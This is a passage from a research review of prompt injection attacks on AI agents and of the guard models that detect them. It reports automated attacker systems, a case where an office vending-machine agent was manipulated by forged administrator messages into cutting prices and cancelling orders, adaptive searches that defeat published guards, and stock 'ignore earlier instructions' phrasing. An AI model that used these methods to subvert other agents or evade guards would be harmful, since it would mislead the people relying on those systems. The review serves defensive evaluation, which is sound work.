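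OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent that takes messages on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system and practised on a simulation. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. Its message contained forged details that made it appear to come from a trusted administrator. An attacker who can't watch the real target can therefore succeed by practising on a copy, at least if the copy is good, and OpenAI was unusually well placed to supply one.

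### What the defender gained

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the training of GPT-5.6, which made the model much more resistant. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on it succeeded in the contest scenarios. After a person corrected one grading error, none of the human attacks from the contest counted as successful. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct injections with forged reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1.

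Some of this resistance reflects more than memorised attacks. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out whole sets of tasks from training, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best one.

The forged-reasoning comparison covers several generations of models, however. OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, so the improvement isn't all due to GPT-Red. The 4% figure also comes from an attacker that had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. It could adapt to GPT-5.6 during the test, but its weights had not been updated for that model. A successor trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better, and Wallace and colleagues intend to build such successors.

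### Sixteen agents sharing notes

In their November 2026 study, Kurakin and colleagues ran many copies of the attacker model together without changing its weights.

They first built 100 test scenarios. Gemini wrote 249 imaginary tools in 53 subject areas, along with user tasks that each required several tools in sequence. Each scenario pairs one of these tasks with an attacker's goal from an unrelated area, and the goal is always a single, usually harmless tool call. They placed the injection in the last tool result that the agent read, and they checked only the agent's next turn.

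An attack succeeds only if the agent calls the right tool with practically all the right arguments, but partial results earn partial scores. For a call that records three vital signs, naming the right tool scores 0.4, and also getting two of the three numbers right raises the score to 0.82. These partial scores help an attacker fix the details, but they don't help with the hardest step, which is getting the agent to act on the injection at all. If the agent ignores the injection, the score is zero, however close it came to obeying. The attackers could also read the agent's responses, which presumably helped more at that step.

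For each scenario, the program starts eight teams of two agents:

1. Each team receives a description of one attack strategy, with examples that worked in the past. Its agents may depart from it.
2. Each agent writes injections and tries them on the target, up to 20 times, for at most 320 trials in total.
3. Between trials, agents can look up the best injections found by their own team or by all teams. They can post notes for their teammate and read summaries of the other teams' notes.
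4. The search ends when any agent succeeds or all of them run out of trials.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which each target resisted the attack, so a lower figure means the attacker succeeded more often. The targets reasoned before acting, and the attackers couldn't see that reasoning.

| Target | Attacker Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 trials | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 150 trials | Attacker Gemini 4 Argon, 320 trials |
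|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The bottom three are open-weight models, and they had almost no resistance to the attacks. Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust, but its 66% depends on when the search stopped. The first 150 trials broke 13 scenarios and the next 170 broke another 21. Successes were becoming more frequent, so more trials would probably have broken more scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the more usual pattern, with 66 scenarios broken early and 24 later.

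The table may also understate what the teams can do. In the main tests, the list of strategies stayed fixed. In a further test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the program started with an empty list and added each new successful strategy for use in later scenarios. After 150 trials, the target still resisted Argon's teams in 5% of scenarios, compared with 34% when the teams used the fixed list. Kurakin and colleagues report no such test with Argon as the target.

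It isn't clear how much the teamwork contributed, because the teams weren't compared with a single agent given the same 320 trials. A strong model might do nearly as well alone.

### What makes a stronger attacker

Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker more than halved the resistance of the two newer Flash models. In the search records, Argon's agents checked the shared results more often and focused sooner on promising ideas. They were also better at making the attacker's tool call look necessary for the user's task and at rewording an injection to arouse less suspicion.

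Among attackers weaker than Argon, though, strength made little difference. Resistance averaged over all seven targets was 42% against both Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, 39% against 3.8 Flash, and 23% against Argon. Small differences mean little, since the report gives resistance for 3.8 Flash attacking 3.6 Flash as 11% in one place and 17% in another.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are better at other kinds of hacking also tend to be better at prompt injection. Argon, the best of the five attackers they compared, scored 87% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. But GLM-5.3 scored 54% and attacked no better than Kimi K3, which scored 32%, so the evidence for the link comes mostly from Argon.

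A model that writes effective injections can still be vulnerable to them. Within 150 trials, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each broke about 3% of Argon's scenarios, slightly more than Gemini 3.8 Flash did, yet both were far easier to break themselves. Being able to write good injections doesn't automatically enable a model to recognise them, so resistance probably has to be trained directly.

### With outside defences on

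All of these figures are for models without the protections that normally surround Gemini, because Google had switched them off. The goals were also harmless, so the attackers didn't have to overcome a model's tendency to refuse harmful actions. The attackers knew the exact tool call they needed and could retry hundreds of times, which few outsiders could do unnoticed.

In a smaller test that was closer to a real product, the researchers ran a version of the method on 80 AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using Google's commercial service with its external defences on. The method succeeded in 6 of the 80 scenarios within 25 queries, while an openly available attack program from Meta succeeded in 2.

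The 7.5% figure doesn't show how much the outside defences helped, because nobody ran the same test with them off. In the main results, the same attacker model, GLM-5.3, broke about 89% of the other scenarios on the same target. But that search had 150 trials instead of 25, and its goals were harmless, whereas AgentDojo's are openly malicious. Either difference could account for much of the gap.

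### Whether attack or defence is gaining

These results could mean that models are becoming robust. With Argon as the attacker, resistance over 150 trials rose from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Argon itself. Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest hardly work on the newest models, and GPT-5.6 resisted an attacker that had reliably broken its predecessors. If defenders keep up this pace, a successful injection might soon take more effort than most attackers would put in.

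The other reading is that attackers improve along with the models, so a high score holds only until a better attacker is used. Gemini 4 Argon had a perfect score over 150 trials when Flash models attacked it, but failed in 13 scenarios when the attacker was as capable as the target. Kurakin and colleagues lean toward this reading.

Their table includes each Gemini model attacking itself, which allows a rough comparison of attack and defence. Over 150 trials, resistance was 17% for 3.6 Flash, 82% for 3.7 Flash, 73% for 3.8 Flash and 87% for Argon. These figures suggest that defence has gained on attack overall, but four models from one company are weak evidence of a trend. Nearly all of the gain came between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash, and the newest model's resistance still falls with more trials.

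Comparing evenly matched attackers and defenders may be misleading for anyone running an application. An application built on Gemini 3.8 Flash keeps that model until somebody replaces it, while attackers can switch to a better one the day it comes out. In this study, that switch alone cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73% to 34%. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on hardening the model alone and should add other layers of defence around it.

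## What guard models detect and how they are scored

A developer who can't retrain the main model can put a guard model in front of it. The term covers two kinds of software that detect different things, and choosing the wrong kind can leave an application with almost no protection from injection.

### Injection classifiers and safety models

An injection classifier is a small model trained on examples of attacks and harmless text. Examples include Meta's Prompt Guard 2, the DeBERTa classifiers from the security company ProtectAI, and PIGuard. (DeBERTa is a family of models that label text instead of writing it.) Each classifier takes a piece of text, often at most 512 tokens, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the text resembles an attack. An application can split a longer document into pieces and flag the document if any piece scores too high.

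Safety models such as Meta's Llama Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are larger language models fine-tuned to recognise harmful content and write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard as using fixed sets of categories, such as violence, weapons and self-harm.

In the shop's review summariser, the two would usually go in different places:

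| | Injection classifier | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | the shopper's question, and each review before it enters the prompt | the shopper's question, and the finished summary |
| What it outputs | a score for resemblance to known attacks | a verdict based on a list of harms |
| What it should flag | a review that orders the model to drop its task | a question about making explosives |

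When a guard of either kind checks a review by itself, it has no access to the shopper's question or the shop's instructions, so it can't reliably determine whether an instruction in the review has any authority. Meta designed its first Prompt Guard to detect a broad range of injections this way. According to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), the first version raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's intent. Meta therefore narrowed Prompt Guard 2 to explicit techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions, new roles for the model, and imitations of role markers. Meta calls these jailbreaks, but many of them are distraction prompts in the sense used for HouYi. Prompt Guard 2 is not meant to detect payloads that have no distraction prompt.

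### Recall, false positives and thresholds

Recall is the share of attacks a guard flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both depend on the threshold, the score above which the application treats an input as an attack. Vendors often set it at 0.5.

Suppose three planted reviews score 0.95, 0.7 and 0.3, while an honest one, which tells shoppers to ignore the other reviews because the shoes run small, scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard catches two of the three attacks but also flags the honest review. Raising the threshold to 0.65 clears the honest review and still catches the same two attacks. Catching the third would require a threshold below 0.3, which would probably flag many more honest reviews.

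AUROC, the ranking measure used for Attention Tracker, averages over all thresholds, so models with similar scores can perform very differently at the strict thresholds developers need. On Meta's private English test, Prompt Guard 1 had an AUROC of 0.987 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.98. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Prompt Guard 1 caught 21.2% of the attacks and Prompt Guard 2 caught 97.5%.

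Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when attacks are rare. If 1 input in 10,000 is an attack, and a guard has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, this is what happens to a million inputs:

| | Attacks | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. In general, if a share *π* of inputs are attacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

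*πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Perfect recall would raise the precision in this example to only 1.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

How much this matters depends on what the application does with an alarm. If the shop just leaves flagged reviews out of its summaries, losing 1% of the honest ones hardly matters. If an employee has to check every flagged review, they will read about 112 for each real attack. False alarms are most disruptive for an agent that stops whenever the guard flags something, because one task can involve several tool calls and any of them can trigger a false alarm. The base rate can also rise quickly, for example when an attacker sends a company thousands of malicious emails.

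### Why a safety model can miss an injection

Safety models, like safety training, are not designed to flag an instruction that is harmless in itself, such as a sentence in an exam answer telling the grading model to give full marks, or a planted review telling a shop's agent to use its email tool. *UniGuardian* (Lin, Lao and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, and gives leaked system prompts and altered classifications as examples of attack goals outside the models' categories.

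In *Important** You should give me full credits!*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) tested the exam case on 30 questions and five grading models. They used three kinds of attack: hand-written instructions, instructions that an attacker model refined using the resulting grades, and a long series of invented examples in which poor answers got full marks. Llama Guard's recall was zero in nearly every combination of grader, attack and set of questions. PIGuard caught 94% of the hand-written attacks, 88% of the refined ones and 78% of the invented examples, and it flagged few honest answers.

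One of the published accuracy figures for Llama Guard is probably a mistake. Against hand-written attacks on one question set, its accuracy is given as 84.5% with GPT-5-mini as the grader, but 50 or 51% with each of the other four graders. The choice of grader shouldn't affect the result, because Llama Guard read only the students' answers. A guard that misses every attack should get about 50% when half the answers contain one.

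Li and colleagues also tested OSS-Guard, a guard that can follow a developer's written policy. With a policy about injection, it caught 96% of the hand-written attacks but only 7% of the refined ones and 3% of the invented examples. So changing the categories can fix the mismatch for familiar attacks without making the guard good at detecting others.

Lin and colleagues found much the same with Llama Guard. They took inputs for three harmless tasks, such as sorting spam from ordinary messages, and added an instruction to print a letter of apology. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51 on all three tasks, which is no better than guessing. Granite Guardian's AUROC ranged from 0.32 to 0.72. Prompt Guard, which Meta built to detect injection, also scored 0.50 on two of the three tasks, so a guard's stated purpose evidently doesn't reliably predict what it will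 catch.

Some evidence suggests the mismatch isn't complete. Oblakov and colleagues, who make a guard themselves, ran 35 guards on the same tests. On 4,417 English injection attempts, three versions of Llama Guard caught between 66% and 71%, and three sizes of Qwen3Guard caught between 73% and 83%. The set has no harmless inputs, so these figures don't measure how many ordinary requests the guards would have flagged. The set may also contain many requests for harmful content, because their company uses "injection" broadly. It describes another of its sets as consisting entirely of injection attempts, but 120 of the 156 are jailbreaks.

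The reverse mismatch also occurs. Over the whole suite, which mostly covers harmful content, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.66 and both versions of Prompt Guard 2 scored below 0.001. The overall score is a geometric mean, so very low scores on a few groups of tests are enough to bring it close to zero.

### Injection classifiers on web pages

Choosing an injection classifier doesn't guarantee good results either. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026; not the StruQ group) compared several guards on pages that a web agent might visit. The table gives their recall on four sets of attacks: one that the researchers made themselves, one that uses deceptive pop-ups, and two existing collections of attacks on web agents, VPI-Bench and EIA.

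| | Researchers' own pages | Pop-ups | VPI-Bench | EIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 93.4% | 33.1% | 64.4% | 10.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 92.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 1.4% | 4.0% | 69.0% | 21.8% |
| WebAgentGuard, 8 billion parameters | 98.4% | 90.2% | 87.6% | 93.7% |

Prompt Guard 2 caught about 2% of the attacks in two of the test sets, none in a third and nearly all in the fourth, so no single detection rate describes its performance. Prompt Guard 1 has a high detection rate in the first column, but its published precision implies that it also flagged about 81% of the harmless pages in that test.

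These tests may be unfair to the older guards. Chen, Cao and colleagues say that developers had trained and evaluated earlier guards mainly for jailbreaks. Their attack pages contain ordinary instructions from a public training set, inserted at random places, and Prompt Guard 2 isn't meant to detect such instructions. WebAgentGuard, by contrast, was trained on pages made in the same way as those in the first column.

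The objection is a fair defence of Prompt Guard 2's developers, who had documented its narrower scope. It is less useful to someone running a web agent, because attackers can choose methods outside that scope. In Geng and colleagues' tests, bare instructions with well-chosen payloads still worked on several recent models.

### Trigger words

Stock phrases probably explain much of the variation in Prompt Guard 2's results. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) measured the effect of such phrases on eleven injection classifiers. They work for a company that uses AI to review contracts, in which the other party could plant instructions. They built 504 sentences by combining six purposes (five harmful, one harmless) with different subjects and styles of wording.

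The larger Prompt Guard 2 gave the plainly worded versions an average score of 0.04. Adding a stock order to ignore earlier instructions at the start raised the average by 0.90, well past a threshold of 0.5. The content of the instruction made almost no difference. The classifier flagged harmful instructions no more often than harmless ones addressed to an AI, and the two flagging rates differed by more than 14 percentage points for only one of the eleven classifiers.

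A guard that relies on such phrases will also flag innocent text that contains them. The PIGuard paper reports that existing guards over-flag harmless text containing words common in attacks, a problem it calls over-defence. It introduces a test set called NotInject to measure the problem and a training method designed to reduce it. This training should make a guard less likely to flag, for example, an honest review that tells shoppers to ignore the other reviews.

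Trigger words aren't the only cause of false alarms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Zhuowen Liu, 2026) describes a simulated banking tool that returned a short message confirming a password change. PIGuard gave the message a score of 1.00, the highest possible, even though it contained no instructions. A guard that blocked the message would have stopped a legitimate task.

Legal language also causes false positives. The second version of ProtectAI's classifier reacted almost as strongly to a standard contract phrase beginning with "notwithstanding" as to an order to ignore earlier instructions. It did much worse on contracts than the first version, flagging 43% of 510 public contracts and 61% of 683 from the company's own collection, compared with 2.4% and 0.6%.

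Placing an injection inside a longer text can also make it harder to detect. The first version of ProtectAI's guard recognised three of four typical injections when given each one alone, but only 2% when Heimann and colleagues put them inside contracts. The surrounding text seems to have weakened the signal from the injections. The guard's low false positive rate on contracts is therefore weak evidence of its value as a defence.

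### Meta's comparison on AgentDojo

A false positive rate doesn't directly measure how many tasks will fail. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore set each guard's threshold so that false alarms reduced the agent's utility, meaning its success at users' tasks, by 3%. They then compared how many AgentDojo attacks still succeeded. Fewer succeeded against Prompt Guard 2 than against the openly available alternatives they tested, including ProtectAI's classifier.

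At the settings for which Meta gives exact results, the larger Prompt Guard 2 reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, and the agents' task success fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%. Meta also tested AlignmentCheck, which has a large language model compare the agent's latest action with the user's original request. This has more information than a classifier reading one tool result. It was more effective but cost more:

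| | Attack success rate | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

Agents completed about a tenth fewer tasks with both guards on than with neither. Meta calls this loss modest, but it might not seem modest to someone whose agent already fails more than half of its tasks.

The comparison uses recorded runs from ten models, so it does not show how the agents would have continued after losing a flagged tool result. It counts an attack as prevented if a guard would have flagged it at any point. All the attacks follow a single template, which frames the injected text as important instructions. Meta warns that this is a narrow class and that Prompt Guard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks, and the results on web pages support this warning.

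### Fifteen detectors on tool outputs

In October 2026, Liu published a broader and more independent comparison of fifteen injection detectors on AgentDojo and on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model and saved the results. Liu then added fixed attacks to the same environments and ran the calls again to find which outputs an attack had changed.

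The comparison also includes BIPIA, an older benchmark with injections in emails, tables and code. The last three columns give recall with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs:

| | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged, default threshold | Recall, AgentDojo | Recall, τ-bench | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, second version | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
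| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard was the best of the fifteen on BIPIA but close to useless on AgentDojo. Another comparison, from 2025, used BIPIA to conclude that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively, which would have misled a developer choosing a guard for an agent. At its default threshold, PIGuard would have stopped about 60% of AgentDojo tasks with no attack present, and ProtectAI's second version would have stopped 69%.

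Liu attributes PIGuard's BIPIA score to its training data, which includes 1,116 complete inputs from that benchmark. The test used different attack strings, but inputs of the same form. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, though only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those and 55.8% of the attacks that weren't in its training data. Training on the attack strings therefore didn't help PIGuard detect them inside tool outputs, and the form of the training text seems to matter more. Horizon Labs' detector, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on text that looks like an agent's input.

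These estimates are still optimistic because the attacks were static and Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless inputs used for the test. A developer would have to set the threshold in advance.

False alarms were more predictable than recall. Detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo tended to do so in τ-bench too. But false alarm rates on ordinary prose predicted these poorly. ProtectAI's second version flagged 1.2% of business emails and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs. On documents retrieved to answer questions, *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) reports a recall of 88.8% and a false positive rate of 7.0% for ProtectAI's classifier, far better than in Liu's tests. A shop choosing a guard for its summariser would learn more from testing the candidates on a few thousand of its own reviews than from any of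 these tables.

Even the Horizon Labs detector did worse outside its speciality. In Heimann and colleagues' tests, it flagged 12% of the public contracts and 15% of the company's own. It ranked contracts with planted attacks above the originals more reliably than any other classifier did, but it often ranked contracts with harmless added text above the originals too.

### General language models as guards

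A developer can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a text contains an injection. Heimann and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a prompt about whom an instruction addresses and what it would do. Opus flagged none of the clean contracts, and ranked every contract with an attack of the kind the classifiers target above its clean original. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged between 2% and 5% of clean contracts and more than 80% of contracts with a harmless instruction to an AI. Using Haiku first and sending Opus only the contracts it flagged removed the false alarms, caught 90% of the attacks, and cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything.

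Those results are far better than any classifier's, but the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the guard's prompt, and they planted the attacks in only 60 contracts from each collection. Smaller general models did worse. Liu gave two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters both the user's request and the tool output. At a 1% false positive rate, they detected between 54% and 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, less than the best classifier on each. On BIPIA they detected 15% and 8%, partly because they were asked whether the text tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested, and some BIPIA attacks only change how the assistant answers the user's own question.

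Prompt injection can also mislead a language model used as a guard. Chen, Cao and colleagues added a fixed instruction telling WebAgentGuard to report that a page was safe. Its recall rose in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the instruction was an obvious sign of an attack, and fell from 93.7% to 90.2% in the other. Meta tries to reduce this risk for AlignmentCheck by showing it the agent's reasoning and actions but not the tool outputs. However, an agent already following a planted instruction may repeat it in its reasoning, so some of the attacker's text can still reach AlignmentCheck.

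## How guard models fare against injections found by search

Most of the detection rates above come from attacks written before the test began. Each attack was tried once, and nobody revised the ones the guard caught. A real attacker can change a blocked injection and send it again, so a developer needs to know how well a guard performs over many tries.

### What repeated tries add up to

Suppose each injection that a reviewer plants has a 2% chance of both passing the shop's guard and making the summariser obey. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 works is

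1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

Halving the chance per try to 1% still gives an attacker with 100 tries a 63% chance of success. To cut that chance to 5%, the shop would need a rate of about 0.05% per try, or one success in 2,000. A test set of a few hundred attacks is too small to reliably distinguish a rate of 0.05% from one of 0.5%.

Real tries aren't independent, which can help the attacker or the defender. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so resending a blocked injection unchanged doesn't help. Cases also differ in difficulty, as they probably did in the tests of Claude Opus 4.5. If one product page in ten had a 20% chance per try and the other nine were safe, the average would still be 2%, but a hundred tries on each page would break only that one. But an attacker who learns from failures does better on later tries. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself, the last 170 tries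 broke more scenarios than the first 150.

The guard's instructions matter too. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) compares instructions for a language model guarding against jailbreaks. With instructions from two general-purpose optimisers, the share of attacks that got through at least once reached 80%, within 40 tries for one optimiser and 100 for the other. With a third set, tuned to keep missed attacks below 10%, the share stayed at or below 7% through 100 tries. The paper's formal guarantee doesn't cover repeated tries, and it tested jailbreaks rather than prompt injections, but the result suggests that some guards resist repeated attacks much better than others.

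### Twelve defences under attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, the researchers used whichever methods they thought most likely to work: gradients, reinforcement learning, a search program or a public contest. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

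For the four guard models in the set, they used the search program and the contest. The search works like this:

1. Keep a database of earlier injections and their scores, including varied ones as well as the best.
2. Show a sample to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which writes eight new candidates.
3. Run the candidates against the agent with its guard switched on.
4. Have a critic model rate each result from 1 to 10, and record what the agent did.
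5. Add the results to the database and repeat, for up to 800 tries per scenario.

The search targeted agents in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the search found a successful injection. The last column instead gives the share of users' tasks that the Gemini agent completed when there was no attack. Model Armor is Google's commercial guard.

| Guard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | SecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed (Gemini) |
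|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96% | 75% | 74% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 94% | 99% | 95% | 75% | 72% |
| ProtectAI | 90% | 94% | 94% | 81% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 82% | 82% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 61% | 64% | 49% | 39% |

The researchers tested three other defences on the same four models. Across all seven defences, the attack success rate exceeded 80% in 19 of the 28 pairings of model and defence.

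Tests with fixed attacks did not reveal this weakness. AgentDojo's standard template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a guard, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios on that model. PIGuard kept the template's success rate at 0 or 1% on every model.

Few searches needed all 800 tries, and gains usually levelled off after 100 to 200. On Gemini with no guard, the median successful search took 13 tries. Prompt Guard 2 raised that to 21 and PIGuard to 46, so the guards did more to slow attacks than to stop them.

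The set-up favoured the attacker, because the search program received each guard's confidence score and its decision to flag or pass. Someone attacking a hosted product would normally see neither. But several of these guards are free to download, and a company that uses one can't rule out that attackers have studied it.

More than 500 people entered the contest, for $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both contestants and the search program attempted, the program broke 69%. The best contestant to try them all broke 75%, and the contestants together broke every one. (The contest's published rates include 0.0% for GPT-5 on one challenge, which may be a rounded figure.)

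Contestants' submissions often had a higher success rate with a guard on than without one. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without Prompt Guard 2 and 23.8% with it. Contestants scored higher for shorter injections, so many probably kept resubmitting trimmed versions of an injection that already worked, and each success counted again. The guard itself is unlikely to have made the agent more likely to follow injected instructions.

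### Where the search did less well

GPT-5 Mini and PIGuard are the main exceptions, though Nasr and colleagues describe them slightly differently from their results. They say the rate for GPT-5 Mini stayed below the usual 80% with every defence, but it reached 81% with ProtectAI. They also limit PIGuard's advantage to the more robust models, but it kept the rate below 80% on all four models.

GPT-5 Mini itself resisted a quarter of the searches without a guard. PIGuard cut the search's success rate from 75% to 49%, and spotlighting, which marks off untrusted text in the prompt, cut it to 47%. Spotlighting made almost no difference on the other three models, where the search still succeeded 99% of the time. Each of these rates has a margin of error of about 11 points because there were only 80 scenarios, and results reportedly varied a lot from run to run, but the drop from 75% to 49% is still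 too large to dismiss.

The researchers believe that a bigger budget would break GPT-5 Mini as well, but they didn't test this. It is plausible, since people succeeded in cases that the program couldn't break. Gains levelled off early, so running a single search for longer would probably add little, and the researchers suggest running several searches in parallel instead. So far, about half of the GPT-5 Mini scenarios with PIGuard remain unbroken by automated search.

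PIGuard's resistance came with a large drop in completed tasks. The Gemini agent completed 74% of users' tasks without a guard and 39% with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini the drop was smaller, from 72% to 54%. Some of the resistance may be a by-product of false alarms. If a guard blocks a tool result that would be harmless without an injection, no injection in that result can succeed, and the scenario counts as a failed attack. For ProtectAI, the researchers left out attacker goals that its false alarms had made impossible. They didn't do this for PIGuard, which may have widened the gap in resistance between the two guards. False alarms probably don't explain the whole gap, because both guards reduced the share of tasks the Gemini agent completed by the same amount.

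Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if a developer adjusted it to an acceptable false positive rate. They didn't measure its performance at such a rate either, although a developer choosing PIGuard would need that figure most.

### Guards on newer attacks

PIArena, the test platform from Geng and colleagues, includes an adaptive attack that rewrites an injection according to how the defence responded. Geng and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as both attacker and target. The table compares attack success on two older benchmarks with averages over PIArena's 13 sets of tasks:

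| | Two older benchmarks, fixed | Bare instruction, fixed | Combined attack, fixed | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44% and 72% | 56% | 72% | 99% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% and 0% | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 0% and 0% | 27% | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | 0% and 29% | 26% | 12% | 45% |

Prompt Guard and PIGuard appear to have solved the problem only in the first column. The last column measures the guards fairly directly, because the undefended target followed almost every injection and so added little resistance of its own. The attacker model had only 4 billion parameters, so a larger one might do even better. DataSentinel looks the strongest of the three guards, but even without attacks it lowered the average task score from 0.74 to 0.55, mostly by blocking long documents.

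Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, tested agents that work through a command line, with injections in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output. They compared five defences on 20 fixed attacks and up to ten tasks, choosing the tasks on which agents were most vulnerable:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
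| Rewriting outside text in neutral language | 41.9% |
| Labels around outside text | 25.7% |
| Hardened instructions, repeated after every step | 14.3% |

The weak result is unsurprising because both guards are safety models. The researchers asked them directly whether a text was meant to override instructions, but this evidently wasn't enough. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the last three defences covered only seven of the tasks for most target models.

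A ranking of defences based on fixed attacks can be reversed once the attacker adapts, so this table doesn't show that careful instructions are safer than guards. The two most successful defences here resemble spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search by Nasr and colleagues broke both spotlighting and prompt sandwiching more often than it broke any of the four guards.

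Nobody appears to have published a test of HouYi's prompts against current guard models. Liu and colleagues included a language-model detector among their six defences but gave no figures, and Suri and McCrae ran their modified HouYi without a guard. Developers may have trained current guards on HouYi's published prompts, so a high detection rate on those would be weak evidence that the guards can detect prompts from a fresh run of the program.

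### Filtering the output

Swept AI, which sells security testing, measured how long defences lasted in its April 2026 test, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. The target was a chatbot with three secrets in its system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both attacker and target. The attacker sent ten prompts per round and reworked the most successful ones for the next.

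| Defence | Round in which the chatbot revealed nearly everything |
|---|---|
| Word patterns and a language-model classifier on the input | 39 |
| Rules against revealing credentials | 49 |
| Tags around the user's input | 84 |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Filter on the output | never, in 500 rounds |

The guard was the first defence to fail. However, each of the top five rows in the table describes a single campaign, and the breakthroughs came suddenly after long stretches with almost no leaks, so the exact order may be partly due to luck. After 25 rounds, the last of those five defences had leaked only fragments, in 0.4% of attacks.

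The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the output filter, whether it ran alone or with all the other defences. (That total is inconsistent with six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. The paper also says that all nine configurations reached complete disclosure, which its own results contradict.) The filter blocks any response that contains text from the system prompt, and the scoring program looks for the same kind of exact match, so a score of zero was almost guaranteed. As the paper acknowledges, a leak in different words could pass the filter and still count as no leak. The result is good evidence that persuasion can't get exact text from the system prompt past the filter, but weaker evidence that the secrets were safe.

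With the output filter removed and every other layer left on, including the classifier, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none leaked a whole secret. Each layer had failed within 2,770 attacks when used alone. The result is somewhat encouraging for guards because it suggests that layers can be much stronger together than apart, but it comes from only one run.

### The case against relying on guards

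The argument that guards can't be an application's main defence has three premises:

1. Attackers can try again after a failure.
2. Some injection exists that passes the guard and makes the model obey.
3. Finding it costs less than the attack is worth.

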